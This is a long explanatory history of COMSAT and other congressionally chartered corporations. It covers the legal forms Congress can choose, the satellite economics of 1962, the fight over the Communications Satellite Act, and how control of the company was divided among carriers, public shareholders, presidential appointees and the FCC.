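# COMSAT and congressionally chartered corporations for strategic technologies

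## What is a congressionally chartered corporation?

The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) was a private, for-profit American company that Congress authorized in 1962 to build and run the United States' share of a worldwide satellite communications system. Telephone and telegraph companies could hold up to half of its voting stock, and other investors, including the general public, held the rest. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* declared that COMSAT would "not be an agency or establishment" of the government, but the President chose three of its fifteen directors, NASA sold it launches, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated its charges and had to approve its borrowing. The economist Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, called it "a new type of legal entity". Through the 1950s, a body that Congress set up for a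 public purpose was usually an agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011), which treats COMSAT as an early break with that practice.

### What a charter is

A congressionally chartered corporation is one that Congress created or authorized by a specific act, whoever owns it. Most American companies incorporate under a state's general incorporation law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* points out that the federal government has no such law, so Congress has to charter each corporation by a separate act. Each charter is negotiated separately, and charters differ a great deal. COMSAT's charter applied the ordinary business law of the District of Columbia by default and added special rules. Congress also kept the right to repeal or amend COMSAT's chartering act at any time, so the company's terms of existence were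 always subject to political change.

Nearly a hundred patriotic and charitable organizations, including the American Legion, hold federal charters that are mostly honorific and bring no federal powers or direct funding. In 1992 Barney Frank, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled requests for these charters, announced that the subcommittee would consider no more. He reportedly called them "a nuisance" because they implied that Congress supervised the organizations when it did not. The Congressional Research Service (2013) lists confusion over which chartered corporations are governmental and which are private as one of the problems they have raised for Congress.

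Official counts of government corporations also differ. A government corporation is one that the federal government owns and that carries out a public task, usually by selling something. *Federally Created Entities* (2009), a census by Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 23. Two years later the Congressional Research Service counted 17, because it left out corporations that do not try to cover their costs from sales. The main statute on the subject, the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, lists corporations by name but, as GAO's *Government Corporations* noted in 1995, neither defines them nor sets criteria for creating one.

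### The forms Congress can choose from

GAO sorted 219 federally created organizations into seven types. Five forms are enough to describe COMSAT and the companies that came after it. Every form between a government agency and an ordinary private firm is to some degree a hybrid, meaning it combines legal features of government and private bodies. The entries in the column on losses follow from who owns and funds each form.

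| Form | Owner | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays for it | Who bears its losses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Federal government | The President, usually with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers, through yearly appropriations | Taxpayers | NASA |
| Wholly owned government corporation | Federal government | The President or another official | Mostly its customers | The Treasury, as sole owner | Tennessee Valley Authority |
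| Mixed-ownership government corporation | Government and private holders | Government and private members, in shares that vary | Both sets of owners, then customers | Both sets of owners | Second Bank of the United States |
| Privately owned chartered company | Shareholders | Mostly the shareholders | Investors and customers | Shareholders, at least on paper | COMSAT |
| Nonprofit set up at an agency's request | No shareholders | The agency or the sitting board | Often the agency, sometimes donors | Whoever funded it, often taxpayers | In-Q-Tel |

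The wholly owned corporation is the least unusual alternative to an agency, and legally it is still an agency. Under the usual test, which President Truman gave in 1948, the form suits programs that are mainly commercial, bring in revenue, could support themselves, and deal with the public in many business transactions. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which sells electricity, fits this test well. Some wholly owned corporations were meant to be temporary. Congress designed the United States Enrichment Corporation, which took over the government's uranium enrichment business, as a step toward privatization, the transfer of a public enterprise to private owners.

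Mixed ownership is an old but uncommon arrangement. The government held shares in the first and second Banks of the United States alongside private investors. A Supreme Court ruling in 1819 cast doubt on the practice, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government has tended to avoid sharing ownership since then. The law still uses the term "mixed ownership", but loosely. For example, GAO classifies the twelve Federal Home Loan Banks as mixed-ownership corporations, although they are owned by their borrowers.

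The government can also become a part-owner without chartering anything, by buying into an existing company. By the mid-1930s the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal rescue lender, owned stakes in about half the country's banks, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The practice has returned, and the Council on Foreign Relations tracker *Washington's Growing Portfolio* lists thirty federal deals involving direct ownership since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion and including a 10 percent stake in Intel. A charter, unlike a purchase of shares, lets Congress write the company's purpose, powers and board into law.

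For privately owned chartered companies, the entry under losses needs the most care. The best-known examples are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home mortgages. They are government-sponsored enterprises, which are federally chartered lenders whose private shareholders elect most of the board. The government explicitly did not guarantee their debts, but investors assumed it would step in anyway and lent to them at low interest rates. The two companies' mortgage portfolios grew from $136 billion in 1990 to $1.6 trillion in 2003. The investors' assumption proved correct in September 2008, when the companies' regulator took control of both, and by 2011 the Treasury had put in $150 billion. Taxpayers had borne much of the risk all along, although the gains had gone to shareholders and managers.

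COMSAT was not a lender, and its charter did not promise a rescue. But there was already concern, which Levin recorded, that small investors might take the President's appointments to the board as a government endorsement of the stock.

In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology that the Central Intelligence Agency expects to need, is a looser kind of hybrid. According to GAO, the CIA rather than Congress created it. It started with $150 million of government money, and its board included executives from private firms such as Lockheed Martin. Methods of selecting directors vary widely among nonprofits of this general type. The Secretary of the Interior appoints the private members of the National Park Foundation's board, while the directors of the National Endowment for Democracy, a federally funded body that supports democratic institutions abroad, fill their own vacancies.

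### Why governments reach for hybrids

One attraction of a privately owned chartered corporation is that investors supply the money. In 1962, supporters of private ownership expected it to draw venture capital into satellite research and to recruit scarce engineers faster than a government system could. They also expected years of losses and wanted the communications companies to bear them instead of the Treasury. Such a corporation can look like a cheap way to get a public service, as long as investors believe it will eventually make a profit.

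Another advantage is freedom from the federal rules on hiring, pay and contracting. For example, Congress established the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit, in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. At its organizing meeting, its members voted themselves salaries of $452,000 a year, $52,000 more than the President earned. Freedom from the contracting rules also has benefits. A firm in dispute with an ordinary agency may have to go through a claims court and then wait for Congress to appropriate the money. By contrast, most government corporations can sue and be sued in their own names, so a contractor who wins can usually collect promptly.

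Another reason to create a corporation is to reduce dependence on the federal budget. Tight controls on federal spending push agencies to look for other revenue, and a corporation funded by its customers does not need an annual appropriation. This is reasonable in principle, because a business whose sales rise and fall cannot plan around a yearly vote. But Congress has also given the corporate title to bodies with nothing to sell. The Legal Services Corporation and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting depend on appropriations. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a principal reason for making them corporations was to insulate them from the central management agencies and their rules, so their "flexibility" consists mostly of less supervision.

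The most respectable reason for chartering a corporation is to serve a public purpose that the market would neglect. Congress created the government-sponsored enterprises to bring credit to borrowers it thought lenders were serving badly. In 1962 it was widely agreed that commercial motives alone would not produce a global satellite system within ten years, and Congress wanted one sooner for foreign policy, military use and prestige against the Soviet Union. It also wanted the system to serve poor countries, even if that service might never cover its costs. If the Secretary of State advised that a link to a particular foreign point was in the national interest, the FCC had to start proceedings to require it.

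These purposes conflict. Levin observed that serving poorer countries might raise the price for everybody else, and that building quickly might hinder the development of a competitive industry. A charter can list all the goals, but management still has to choose among them, and in a for-profit company it does so under shareholder scrutiny.

### What a communications satellite does

A communications satellite relays radio signals between ground stations. A telephone call travels over ordinary lines to a ground station, which transmits it to the satellite. The satellite sends it down to another ground station, possibly on another continent, and ordinary lines carry it the rest of the way. Before satellites, intercontinental calls went by undersea cable or ground-based radio.

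In the early 1960s engineers could choose between two satellite system designs that differed mainly in altitude. In medium orbit, at about 6,000 nautical miles (11,000 kilometers), satellites move across the sky. Levin calls this altitude low, but it is now called medium. Two ground stations can communicate only while the same satellite is in view of both, so the system needs perhaps fifteen to forty satellites. In geostationary orbit, about 19,300 nautical miles (35,700 kilometers) above the equator, a satellite circles at the same rate as the earth turns, so it appears stationary from the ground. Three well-placed satellites in this orbit can cover virtually every inhabited place.

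The choice of orbit also shifted costs between the satellites and the ground stations. Medium-orbit satellites were relatively simple, but each of their ground stations would cost an estimated $9.4 million, against $1.3 million for a geostationary station. Geostationary satellites were more complicated, and early ones would have cost several times as much as a medium-orbit fleet. In 1962 medium orbit seemed by far the more practical option. Congress's hurry to get satellites into orbit therefore favored that design, even though few companies could afford to build its ground stations for themselves.

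### Why one system looked like enough

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could. It typically arises where nearly all the cost comes before the first sale. Suppose a satellite system costs *F* dollars a year to own and run, however much traffic it carries, and customers want *q* telephone channels in total. One system supplies them at *F*/*q* per channel. If two identical systems split the channels equally, each costs *F* and supplies *q*/2 channels, so the cost per channel doubles to 2*F*/*q*. This holds as long as one system can carry all *q* channels.

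Forecasts from the time implied that a global satellite system would have far more capacity than it needed. A 1960 estimate gave a system of twenty satellites and twenty-six ground stations about 7,800 voice channels by 1970. The world's intercontinental links had 543 channels in 1960, and even liberal forecasts put demand in 1970 at 4,650. A single system that captured all of that demand would have been about 40 percent idle, and two systems sharing it would have been about 70 percent idle. Cables would also have carried some of the traffic. No early estimate that Levin reviewed showed a global system becoming solvent before 1970 or 1975.

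Radio frequencies were also scarce. The weak satellites of the period needed so much spectrum that any major region was limited to about 10,000 voice channels. Each new system would also have required new negotiations with many governments at once, whereas a cable required an agreement with only one.

Levin thought the barriers were serious but insurmountable only in the short run, and his caution was justified. The cost alone was not prohibitive. Estimates in 1962 ran to $400–500 million, while AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, and the British Post Office planned to spend $363 million on new undersea cable between 1963 and 1965. Congress was also partly responsible for how high the barriers were, because it rushed and assumed that one company should own both the satellites and the ground stations. And a monopoly over satellites would not be a monopoly over international calls,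 because cable was improving quickly. Its cost per mile for each voice circuit fell to a seventh of its 1956 level by 1963.

### What regulating a carrier means

If a single supplier can serve a market at the lowest cost, breaking it up wastes money, but leaving it unregulated lets it charge what it likes. The United States usually allowed such a monopoly and regulated it as a carrier, a company that must carry messages for all customers on published terms. For COMSAT, the FCC had to ensure that charges were "just and reasonable" and that every authorized carrier got access without discrimination. The FCC also approved the system's technical characteristics, licensed each ground station and policed competitive bidding for equipment. It could block or order large additions to the system, depending on whether the public needed them.

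Price control of this kind depends on the rate base, the pool of investment on which the regulator lets a carrier earn a return. The carrier's customers end up paying for whatever goes into the rate base, so some people argued for using it to cover the losses that everyone expected from satellites. Congress allowed this only in part. Under the original text of the Act, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, a carrier could add COMSAT bonds to its rate base if the FCC agreed, but could not add COMSAT voting shares.

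COMSAT's position made the FCC's job harder because it sold channels mainly to AT&T and the other carriers, which sold calls to the public. Levin called it a "common carrier's common carrier". The carriers could easily keep any savings from satellites as profit, so the Act required the FCC to set accounting and pricing rules that would pass the savings on to callers. There was considerable unease about whether the FCC could do this, given its record on rates. Congress therefore also set rules on who could own COMSAT and who could sit on its board, hoping these would produce some of the results that competition would otherwise have forced.

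## Why did Congress create a private satellite company in 1962, and who opposed it?

The rules on ownership and board seats settled an argument that began in the first months of the Kennedy administration. The budget Kennedy inherited from Eisenhower contained no money for communications satellite research. A private company, almost certainly AT&T, was to invest $10 million instead. Edward Welsh ran the staff of the Space Council, a committee of cabinet officers and agency heads that advised the President on space. He thought this plan would give AT&T a monopoly with no arrangements to regulate it. According to the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984), he advised Kennedy in March 1961 to put the $10 million in the federal budget, and in May Kennedy asked Congress for $50 million more.

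Kennedy's policy statement of July 24, 1961, which Welsh drafted, favored private ownership as long as it was consistent with other national goals. In November Welsh began drafting a bill to create the company. While Kennedy was in Florida reading the draft, a senator from his own party decided to introduce a rival bill.

### Three plans for owning the system

Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate's space committee, proposed a bill that would have limited ownership of the satellite company to the carriers that already sold overseas calls and telegrams. As Welsh remembered it, each share would have cost a million dollars, and AT&T would have held the most stock because it had the most business. Welsh also noticed that some of the bill's wording was identical to his own unpublished draft, and he concluded that somebody had shown the draft to Kerr.

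The case for carrier ownership was stronger than Welsh allowed. Its supporters saw satellites as an addition to the cables and radio links the carriers already ran, and thought the carriers were the right ones to negotiate with foreign telephone authorities. Even Kennedy (1962), in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, saw some merit in the argument that the carriers could use their rate bases to cover the early losses. A new company with no other business would have to recover those losses from satellite users alone, and its prices might drive them away.

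The administration's bill, which Kennedy sent to Congress with that letter on February 7, 1962, was meant to keep this advantage while opening the company to everyone. It provided for Class A stock, which anyone could buy, and Class B stock, which was reserved for carriers. Only Class A shares paid dividends and carried votes, but carriers could include their Class B shares in their rate base. No investor could hold more than 25 percent of the outstanding Class A stock, and no stockholder could vote for more than two of the nine to thirteen directors. Kennedy argued that the system would be a "government-created monopoly" based on federal research, so reserving it for a few existing companies would be unfair.

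Welsh had set the share price at $1,000 to keep people of modest means away from a speculative stock, but Kennedy wanted it below $100 so that many people could buy.

The third plan was public ownership. Its main supporters in the Senate were Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who ran the antitrust subcommittee, and Wayne Morse of Oregon. Levin describes two versions. In one, NASA would have set up the satellites and the government would have kept ownership of them, while private contractors ran them for a fee and built their own ground stations. In the other, a government corporation would have built and operated both the satellites and the stations and rented out channels.

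Levin took this plan seriously and compared it to the highway system. The government builds roads and trucking companies use them, so a carrier that owned the satellites as well as the ground stations would be like a trucking company that owned the turnpike. A public owner would have had no reason to favor one carrier over another. It could also have absorbed the loss when a better design made the first satellites obsolete, and recovered the taxpayers' development money directly.

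Kefauver also had a fallback position, which his staff director described in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985). If Congress insisted on private ownership, Kefauver thought it should make the research available to all interested companies and let them compete.

The administration dropped the idea of public ownership early. Welsh believed private companies should do whatever they could and would do in the public interest, and he was sure Congress would reject a government corporation.

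### A divided administration, and AT&T

The executive branch did not agree on the alternative. NASA and the FCC both recommended limiting ownership to carriers, and the FCC wanted to limit it further, to international carriers. Critics said the FCC had adopted the carriers' plan too eagerly after asking the companies it regulated for advice. Welsh hinted that NASA administrator James Webb's reservations were related to his closeness to Kerr.

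The Defense and State Departments were content with broad ownership. They had other priorities. Defense wanted better military communications, and State saw satellites as a way to speed up development in poor countries. In April 1961, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told the Vice President that communications satellites offered the best chance of taking the initiative in space from the Soviet Union.

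The Justice Department was the most hostile to a carrier monopoly. Lee Loevinger, who headed its Antitrust Division, distrusted the FCC after a series of scandals there in the 1950s. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), he said he suspected he had shared the usual antitrust view of the time, that regulating a monopoly was "something between ineffective and sham". It is less clear whether he wanted public ownership. Museum.tv's *Communications Satellite Corporation* lists him among the supporters whom Morse and Kefauver rallied, but Loevinger had no clear memory of taking that side. Levin cites his testimony for building competitive safeguards into the structure of the company, an idea much closer to the administration's position.

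AT&T was in the best position to build a satellite system alone, but nobody in Congress formally proposed that it do so. The company backed a consortium of international carriers that might later admit equipment makers and the public. Levin thought this was partly tactical, because a choice between AT&T and the government might have gone to the government. He also suggested that a bolder AT&T could have launched a complete set of experimental satellites and presented Congress with a working system.

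AT&T had designed and built its Telstar satellites at its own expense and insisted on paying NASA to launch them. In Kappel (1965), *Frederick R. Kappel Oral History Interview*, the company's chairman said that AT&T had simply wanted the government to get the satellites into orbit so that it could use them like cables. Kennedy sent his bill to Congress five months before Telstar flew in July 1962, although Kappel remembered the bill as a result of Telstar's success. The bill was before the Senate when Telstar flew, and the flight gave both sides evidence by showing that a private company could do the work and that AT&T was likely to dominate.

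AT&T's size worried other businesses too. Western Union feared that AT&T would route traffic through its own ground stations and undercut everyone else's. Equipment makers expected AT&T to manufacture its own satellites and shut them out. Kappel said AT&T never intended to do so. General Electric and Lockheed advocated early on for a company that equipment makers could join as owners.

### Was Congress giving away public research?

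Opponents objected mainly that Congress was about to give a private monopoly technology that taxpayers had paid for. Fensterwald estimated that taxpayers had already spent several billion dollars on it.

Kappel denied that any of the technology in the satellite itself came from government spending. He said AT&T had already used all of it in its microwave network on the ground. He may have been right about the electronics, but AT&T could not put a satellite into orbit without rockets that the government had developed. Kappel also said that federal money made up about half of AT&T's research and development budget. Most of that money paid for military work, but the size of the federal share makes it harder to believe that the company's knowledge was strictly separate from the government's.

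Kennedy did not dispute the objection's premise. In his letter, he called the system a "Federally-developed enterprise" and concluded that the public should be able to buy shares in it. This was only a partial answer, because buyers had to pay for their shares, and taxpayers who didn't buy any could get a return only through launch fees or cheaper calls. Cheaper calls depended on the FCC and would help only the people who made them. As for launch fees, Levin still listed it as an open question in 1965 whether NASA would recover any of its development costs. Loevinger, who joined the FCC in 1963, later argued that the public was owed lower rates because COMSAT had started with a government endowment.

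Supporters first replied that private ownership would be faster. Welsh thought that if the government waited for the market, a satellite company might take many years to appear, or never do so. That is a good argument for Congress to act, but it doesn't show that the owner had to be private. Fensterwald's side saw no emergency and thought the work could continue as a government program.

Telstar is the best evidence for the speed argument. Kappel said his satellites were nearly ready while officials were still working out how to charge a corporation for a launch. NASA had ordered its own satellite, Relay, from RCA and scheduled it to fly first, but Relay was late and Telstar launched before it. This is only one case, and it favors an experienced carrier with its own laboratories. It is weak evidence about a new company that would have to start by hiring a staff.

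The supporters' second reply was that investors would supply the capital and bear the early losses. This was probably their strongest point, although the rate-base provision weakened it by shifting some of the cost to telephone customers. The sums in the debate were also unreliable. Loevinger recalled testifying to a forecast of roughly $10 billion of satellite traffic a year. Weeks later, somebody discovered that the figure had an extra zero. He tried to correct it, but people kept using the original figure. He doubted that the error made much difference, because they would have fought almost as hard over a smaller sum.

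Supporters also appealed to Cold War prestige. Welsh said the United States was slightly ahead of the Soviet Union in communications satellites and wanted to stay ahead. When an interviewer raised the Soviet threat, Fensterwald replied that the Soviets did not have a private company. Prestige was a reason to hurry, so it mattered which owner would be fastest. It was also an argument against AT&T, since some senators did not want a single giant company to represent the country abroad.

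The opponents were right that the public had paid for much of the technology and that the bill did not guarantee repayment. Their claim that nothing about satellites required a monopoly was less convincing. Forecasts of idle capacity suggested otherwise, and Kefauver's own first choice was a government monopoly. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who should own the only system.

### The filibuster and the votes

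Kerr's Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences took up both bills, as the title of its *Communications satellite legislation* (1962) shows. The administration's bill survived with amendments, and Kerr let his own die. Welsh counted only two significant changes to his draft by the time it became law. Congress revised the rule on how much the carriers could own and let the President appoint three directors. Fensterwald thought splitting the stock between the carriers and the public was better than giving everything to AT&T, but he expected AT&T to dominate the company anyway.

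The House passed the bill 354–9. The Senate began its debate in mid-June, and the opponents, who did not have the votes to defeat the bill, filibustered. Liberals had condemned this tactic for years because southern senators used it to block civil rights bills. *Turning Point*, a historical note from the Senate, counts ten Democrats among the filibusterers. Fensterwald, who organized the group, remembered 22. Only one of them, Russell Long of Louisiana, knew how to run a filibuster, and he spent two or three hours teaching the rest. When Morse learned that Majority Leader Mike Mansfield was quietly preparing to cut off debate, he shouted on the Senate floor that he did not believe Mansfield.

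Fensterwald maintained that the filibuster came within days of winning. Several routine laws were due to expire on June 30, and he expected the administration to abandon the satellite bill to renew them. By his account, Albert Gore of Tennessee, the father of the later Vice President, then gave way out of patriotic duty, and a vote to end debate succeeded after several earlier votes had failed. The Senate's list, *Cloture Motions*, contradicts much of this. It records only one motion to end debate on the bill, which Mansfield filed on August 11 and the Senate passed on August 14. A week earlier, the bill was still in the Foreign Relations Committee, according to *Update on Communication Satellite Corporation Formation* (1962), an archive's summary of one of Kerr's letters. Fensterwald was speaking 23 years later and may have merged a pause in the debate around the end of June with the August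 vote.

He was right that the vote was close. The motion carried 63–27 and needed two-thirds of the senators voting, or 60 of 90, so four changed votes would have defeated it. (*Turning Point* gives the requirement as 67 votes, but 63 were enough.) The Senate had voted to end a debate only four times since it adopted the procedure, called cloture, 45 years earlier, most recently in 1927. Western senators who supported the bill cast the deciding votes, although many of them opposed cloture on principle. Fensterwald also recalled telephone calls from the White House.

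The Senate rejected amendments to the bill that week. Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > Senate > Vote 327*, an entry in a database of congressional roll calls, records the vote that most directly tested support for public ownership. In the table, to "table" an amendment means to kill it without a vote on the amendment itself.

| Date (1962) | Proposal | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 13 | Gore: the State Department, not the company, to conduct or supervise all foreign agreements | Rejected 19–56 | Voteview |
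| August 15 | Morse: a government Communications Satellite Authority to own the system | Tabled 73–13 | Voteview |
| August 15 | Kefauver: carriers' non-voting securities to stay out of their rate bases | Tabled 72–14 | Voteview |
| August 16 | Kefauver: a Space Communications Commission, as a substitute | Tabled 64–11 | Voteview |

The three votes after cloture probably exaggerate how much senators disliked the proposals. Kappel said the bill's managers got cloture by agreeing to drop all amendments. If so, some senators may have voted to table an amendment just to finish the bill. Even so, a majority of 60 on Morse's amendment supports Welsh's judgment that a government corporation could not have passed. Many of the 27 senators who voted against cloture were probably defending the right to debate, since only 13 sided with Morse the next day.

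A quarter of the senators voting supported Gore's amendment, compared with 15 percent for Morse's. Gore's amendment raised the narrower question of whether a private company should make agreements with foreign governments on behalf of the United States. Its defeat left COMSAT free to take part in negotiating such agreements.

The Senate then passed the bill 66–11. The House accepted the Senate's changes 372–10 on August 27, according to Voteview, and Kennedy signed the Act on August 31.

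### Who proposed the presidential directors?

Loevinger recalled that the bill was close to an impasse in the Senate when he suggested to Nicholas Katzenbach, the Justice Department official negotiating with Congress, that the President should appoint some of the directors. He thought this probably did as much as anything else to break the deadlock, because it gave each camp something: AT&T got a large share, the public got stock, and the government got seats on the board. But he repeatedly warned his interviewer that his memory was vague.

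Welsh told the COMSAT History Project that it was Kerr's idea to have the President appoint three directors. Welsh's own draft would have had the head of COMSAT report to the White House. Kerr almost shouted in objection because he did not want White House spies in the company, but he then insisted on the presidential appointments. Welsh found this inconsistent and never understood the motive, though he thought Kerr had recommended a couple of people for the seats.

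The documents narrow down when presidential appointees were added to the board. Kennedy's letter of February 7 describes the board in some detail but does not mention them. The final text, in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, has three. Welsh associated Kerr's demand with the hearings in Kerr's committee, which had already amended the bill by April 10, when the Senate Committee on Commerce opened the next round of hearings (*Communications satellite legislation*, 1962). If Welsh was right, the provision was in the bill about two months before the filibuster started and cannot have ended it.

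The two accounts may be compatible. Loevinger believed that Katzenbach was an assistant attorney general at the time and became deputy only after Byron White left for the Supreme Court in April 1962. That would put their conversation in the spring, while the committees were still rewriting the bill. Loevinger could have suggested the idea to Katzenbach, who took it to Kerr, and Welsh could then have first heard it from Kerr. This is a guess, but it fits the dates better than a bargain in August. The committee's amended text from that spring would be better evidence than either man's memory.

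The two men also saw the purpose of the three directors appointed by the president differently. Loevinger said they were there to serve the government's interest. He avoided the phrase "public interest" because he thought partisans used it to mean whatever they liked. He had no particular kind of person in mind as a director. Welsh had testified against the provision, arguing that three presidential appointees on the board would leave people unsure whether the company was private.

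## Who controlled COMSAT, on paper and in practice?

The Communications Satellite Act divided control of COMSAT among the carriers, the other shareholders and the President, so that none could run the company alone. In practice, COMSAT's managers made most of the decisions and chose many of the directors who were supposed to supervise them. The FCC and the carriers restrained the managers more than the President's appointees did.

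### Shares and seats

COMSAT had one class of common stock, with one vote per share, divided into two series. Anyone could buy Series I, but only carriers that the FCC had authorized could hold Series II. Jerome Breslow, who joined the corporate secretary's office in 1966 and later ran it, thought that perhaps 150 to 200 carriers were authorized, according to the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984).

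In JAXA's copy of the Act, carriers together could own no more than half the voting stock once the first sale was over. No other shareholder could own more than 10 percent of that stock, and foreigners could hold no more than 20 percent of the shares not owned by carriers. As a carrier, AT&T could buy far more than 10 percent. Congress instead restrained it by letting the FCC order one carrier to sell shares to another at a fair price, and by barring any carrier from voting for more than three directors.

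All fifteen directors had to be US citizens. Each year the carriers elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected six, who were usually called the public directors. The President appointed the remaining three, with the Senate's consent, to staggered three-year terms.

Shareholders voted cumulatively, so a holder of 100 shares had 600 votes in an election for six seats and could give them all to one candidate. To be certain of one of the six seats, a holder needed just over a seventh of the votes, or about 14.3 percent, because seven candidates cannot each receive more than a seventh. An ordinary investor at the 10 percent limit would have owned 20 percent of Series I, enough to elect one public director but not two.

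The same arithmetic applied to the carriers. International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) sold overseas telegraph and telex services. Its director Ted Westfall recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Ted Westfall* (1985) that ITT bought about 21 percent of the stock. He must have meant 21 percent of the carriers' half, since an interviewer for the project put ITT's holding at about 1.05 million shares. That holding assured ITT of one seat, and the cap on AT&T probably helped it get a second. AT&T took its maximum of three, and an executive of Hawaiian Telephone filled the sixth carrier seat.

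### What the votes added up to

Suppose all fifteen directors vote and a motion needs a simple majority of eight. If the six carrier directors, six public directors and three presidential directors each vote as a bloc, no group can win alone, but any two can win together. In this simple case, the three presidential directors have as much power as either group of six. Schrader, an Air Force lawyer, expected them to hold the balance of power for this reason in *The Communications Satellite Corporation* (1965).

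But the three could not block a motion by themselves, because the Act gave them no veto and they needed five of the other twelve directors to vote with them. If each of those twelve had been equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, the three voting together would have decided the result about 61 percent of the time. Real directors do not vote at random, and this board rarely divided, so the figure shows only how much influence the three could have had on a more divided board.

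The carriers were also less united than in the simple case. The six public directors could form a majority of eight with ITT's two directors, without AT&T or the President's appointees. When the carrier directors left the room because of a conflict of interest, nine directors remained and a majority was five, so the six public directors could win on their own.

### The government's powers outside the boardroom

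The President's influence over COMSAT was greatest at the beginning. He appointed the incorporators, who served as the first board and hired the first managers, and he approved the articles of incorporation. Schrader noted that the Act gave the President no say over later amendments to those articles. After the first shareholders' meeting he still appointed three directors, and every January he had to report to Congress on the national satellite program. He also had general responsibility for keeping the company's foreign dealings in line with foreign policy.

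The State Department could advise COMSAT on its business negotiations with foreign bodies but could not control them. Under the Act's closing sections, in JAXA's *Miscellaneous*, COMSAT had to notify the Department of these negotiations, and the Department had to explain any relevant foreign policy considerations. The provision did not require the company to follow the advice. Schrader pointed out that COMSAT also decided for itself what counted as a business negotiation. He would have preferred the Department to conduct all talks with foreign governments, which is close to what Senator Gore had proposed in 1962.

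NASA had strong practical leverage over COMSAT, which had no other way to reach orbit. But the Act made NASA a paid supplier and technical adviser, with no general authority over the business. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to stop COMSAT from acting against the purposes Congress had declared. This power was broad on paper, but a lawsuit is a clumsy way to influence an ordinary business decision.

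The FCC had the most control. It had powers over rates, equipment purchases and borrowing, and COMSAT needed its approval to issue new stock. In July 1963, before the company had sold any shares, the FCC approved a $600,000 bank loan but reserved $500,000 of it for research and design. COMSAT complained that the FCC was taking over the directors' job. That summer the FCC also criticized the directors for not yet offering stock to the public.

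COMSAT's first chairman, Leo Welch, had headed Standard Oil of New Jersey. Loevinger, who was by then an FCC commissioner, told the COMSAT History Project that Welch once lost his temper at a meeting and said he had never met such government interference in his business. Loevinger asked whether he had ever worked in a regulated business, and Welch admitted that he had not.

Schrader thought the FCC's powers might undermine COMSAT's status as a private company. He expected the question to reach the courts through an injury claim against the federal government over something COMSAT had done. The court would then ask whether the government supervised the company's operations in detail and controlled its finances. Under that test, the FCC's conditions on a bank loan would matter more than the government's three seats on the fifteen-member board.

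### The share sale and the shareholder who sued

The incorporators started with no appropriation and no stock to sell, so they borrowed. Leonard Marks, one of the incorporators, remembered raising $10 million from ten banks in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Leonard Marks* (1985). Carl Reber, a COMSAT finance officer, said in the COMSAT Oral History Project's *Interview with Carl Reber* (1984) that ten banks had each offered up to $500,000, or $5 million in total, and that COMSAT had drawn a little over $2 million. Schrader also reported a $5 million line of credit, so Reber is probably right.

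In June 1964 COMSAT sold ten million shares at $20 each, well below the $100 ceiling in the Act. The carriers and the public each bought half. The sale raised about $196 million after fees and expenses, and left the company with roughly 130,000 shareholders.

COMSAT had raised more money than it needed. Reber estimated in hindsight that $140 million would have paid for the international system. The incorporators had raised enough for a fleet of medium-orbit satellites, which COMSAT might have had to finance without foreign partners. The company then chose the cheaper geostationary design. Westfall thought half the money would have been enough and proposed returning the rest to the shareholders, but no other director supported him. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Joseph McConnell* (1985), McConnell, who chaired COMSAT through most of the 1970s, called such criticism foolish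 because the money had let the company operate freely. Part of that freedom was from FCC supervision, because for about fourteen years COMSAT had no long-term debt for the FCC to approve.

The incorporators called the first shareholders' meeting for September 17, 1964, and asked shareholders to elect six of the incorporators as the public directors. A shareholder named Poirier, who owned 210 shares worth $4,200, also wanted to run. He asked for a list of shareholders so he could write to them for support. The company's secretary told him he could get one from COMSAT's transfer agent, the Chicago institution that kept its share records, if he paid a fee and swore to use the list properly. Poirier claimed that the company had also refused to show him its own copy in Washington, which the secretary denied. Poirier sued to stop the meeting.

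Two days before the meeting, the judge in *Poirier v. Welch* (1964), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, refused to block it. He found nothing unlawful in the board nominating its own members and considered the practice a business judgment that courts should leave alone. He also weighed Poirier's tiny holding against the expense and inconvenience of canceling the meeting, and said that the public and the government had an interest in COMSAT's business going ahead.

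Poirier's case was weak, since he could apparently have bought the list. But the judge also treated COMSAT's public purpose as a reason to leave the sitting board in place, even though Congress had tried to help small shareholders by letting any of them inspect the company's records, however few shares they owned.

The President had also appointed the incorporators. If the shareholders elected the proposed slate, as they presumably did, nine of the fifteen directors had first joined the board by presidential appointment.

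Managers continued to fill the public seats this way. Breslow said managers proposed a slate every year for the public directors, though never for the carriers' seats. In theory, investors could have combined their votes to elect somebody else, but they would have had to organize part of a very scattered body of shareholders. McConnell said he had invited many of the directors himself. The public directors elected in 1969 included COMSAT's president, chairman and former chairman, according to a company newsletter (COMSAT, 1969).

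The choice of transfer agent was an early example of an insider winning business for his own company. Breslow had heard from directors that the incorporators were about to give the work to a New York bank when one of them, the head of Continental Illinois in Chicago, insisted on his own bank. He won a very close vote, and Breslow thought the choice was a disaster for COMSAT.

### The presidential directors

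President Johnson filled the first three presidential seats with Frederic Donner, the head of General Motors; George Meany, the president of the AFL-CIO labor federation; and a university president. Loevinger did not much admire Johnson's appointments but considered them good politics.

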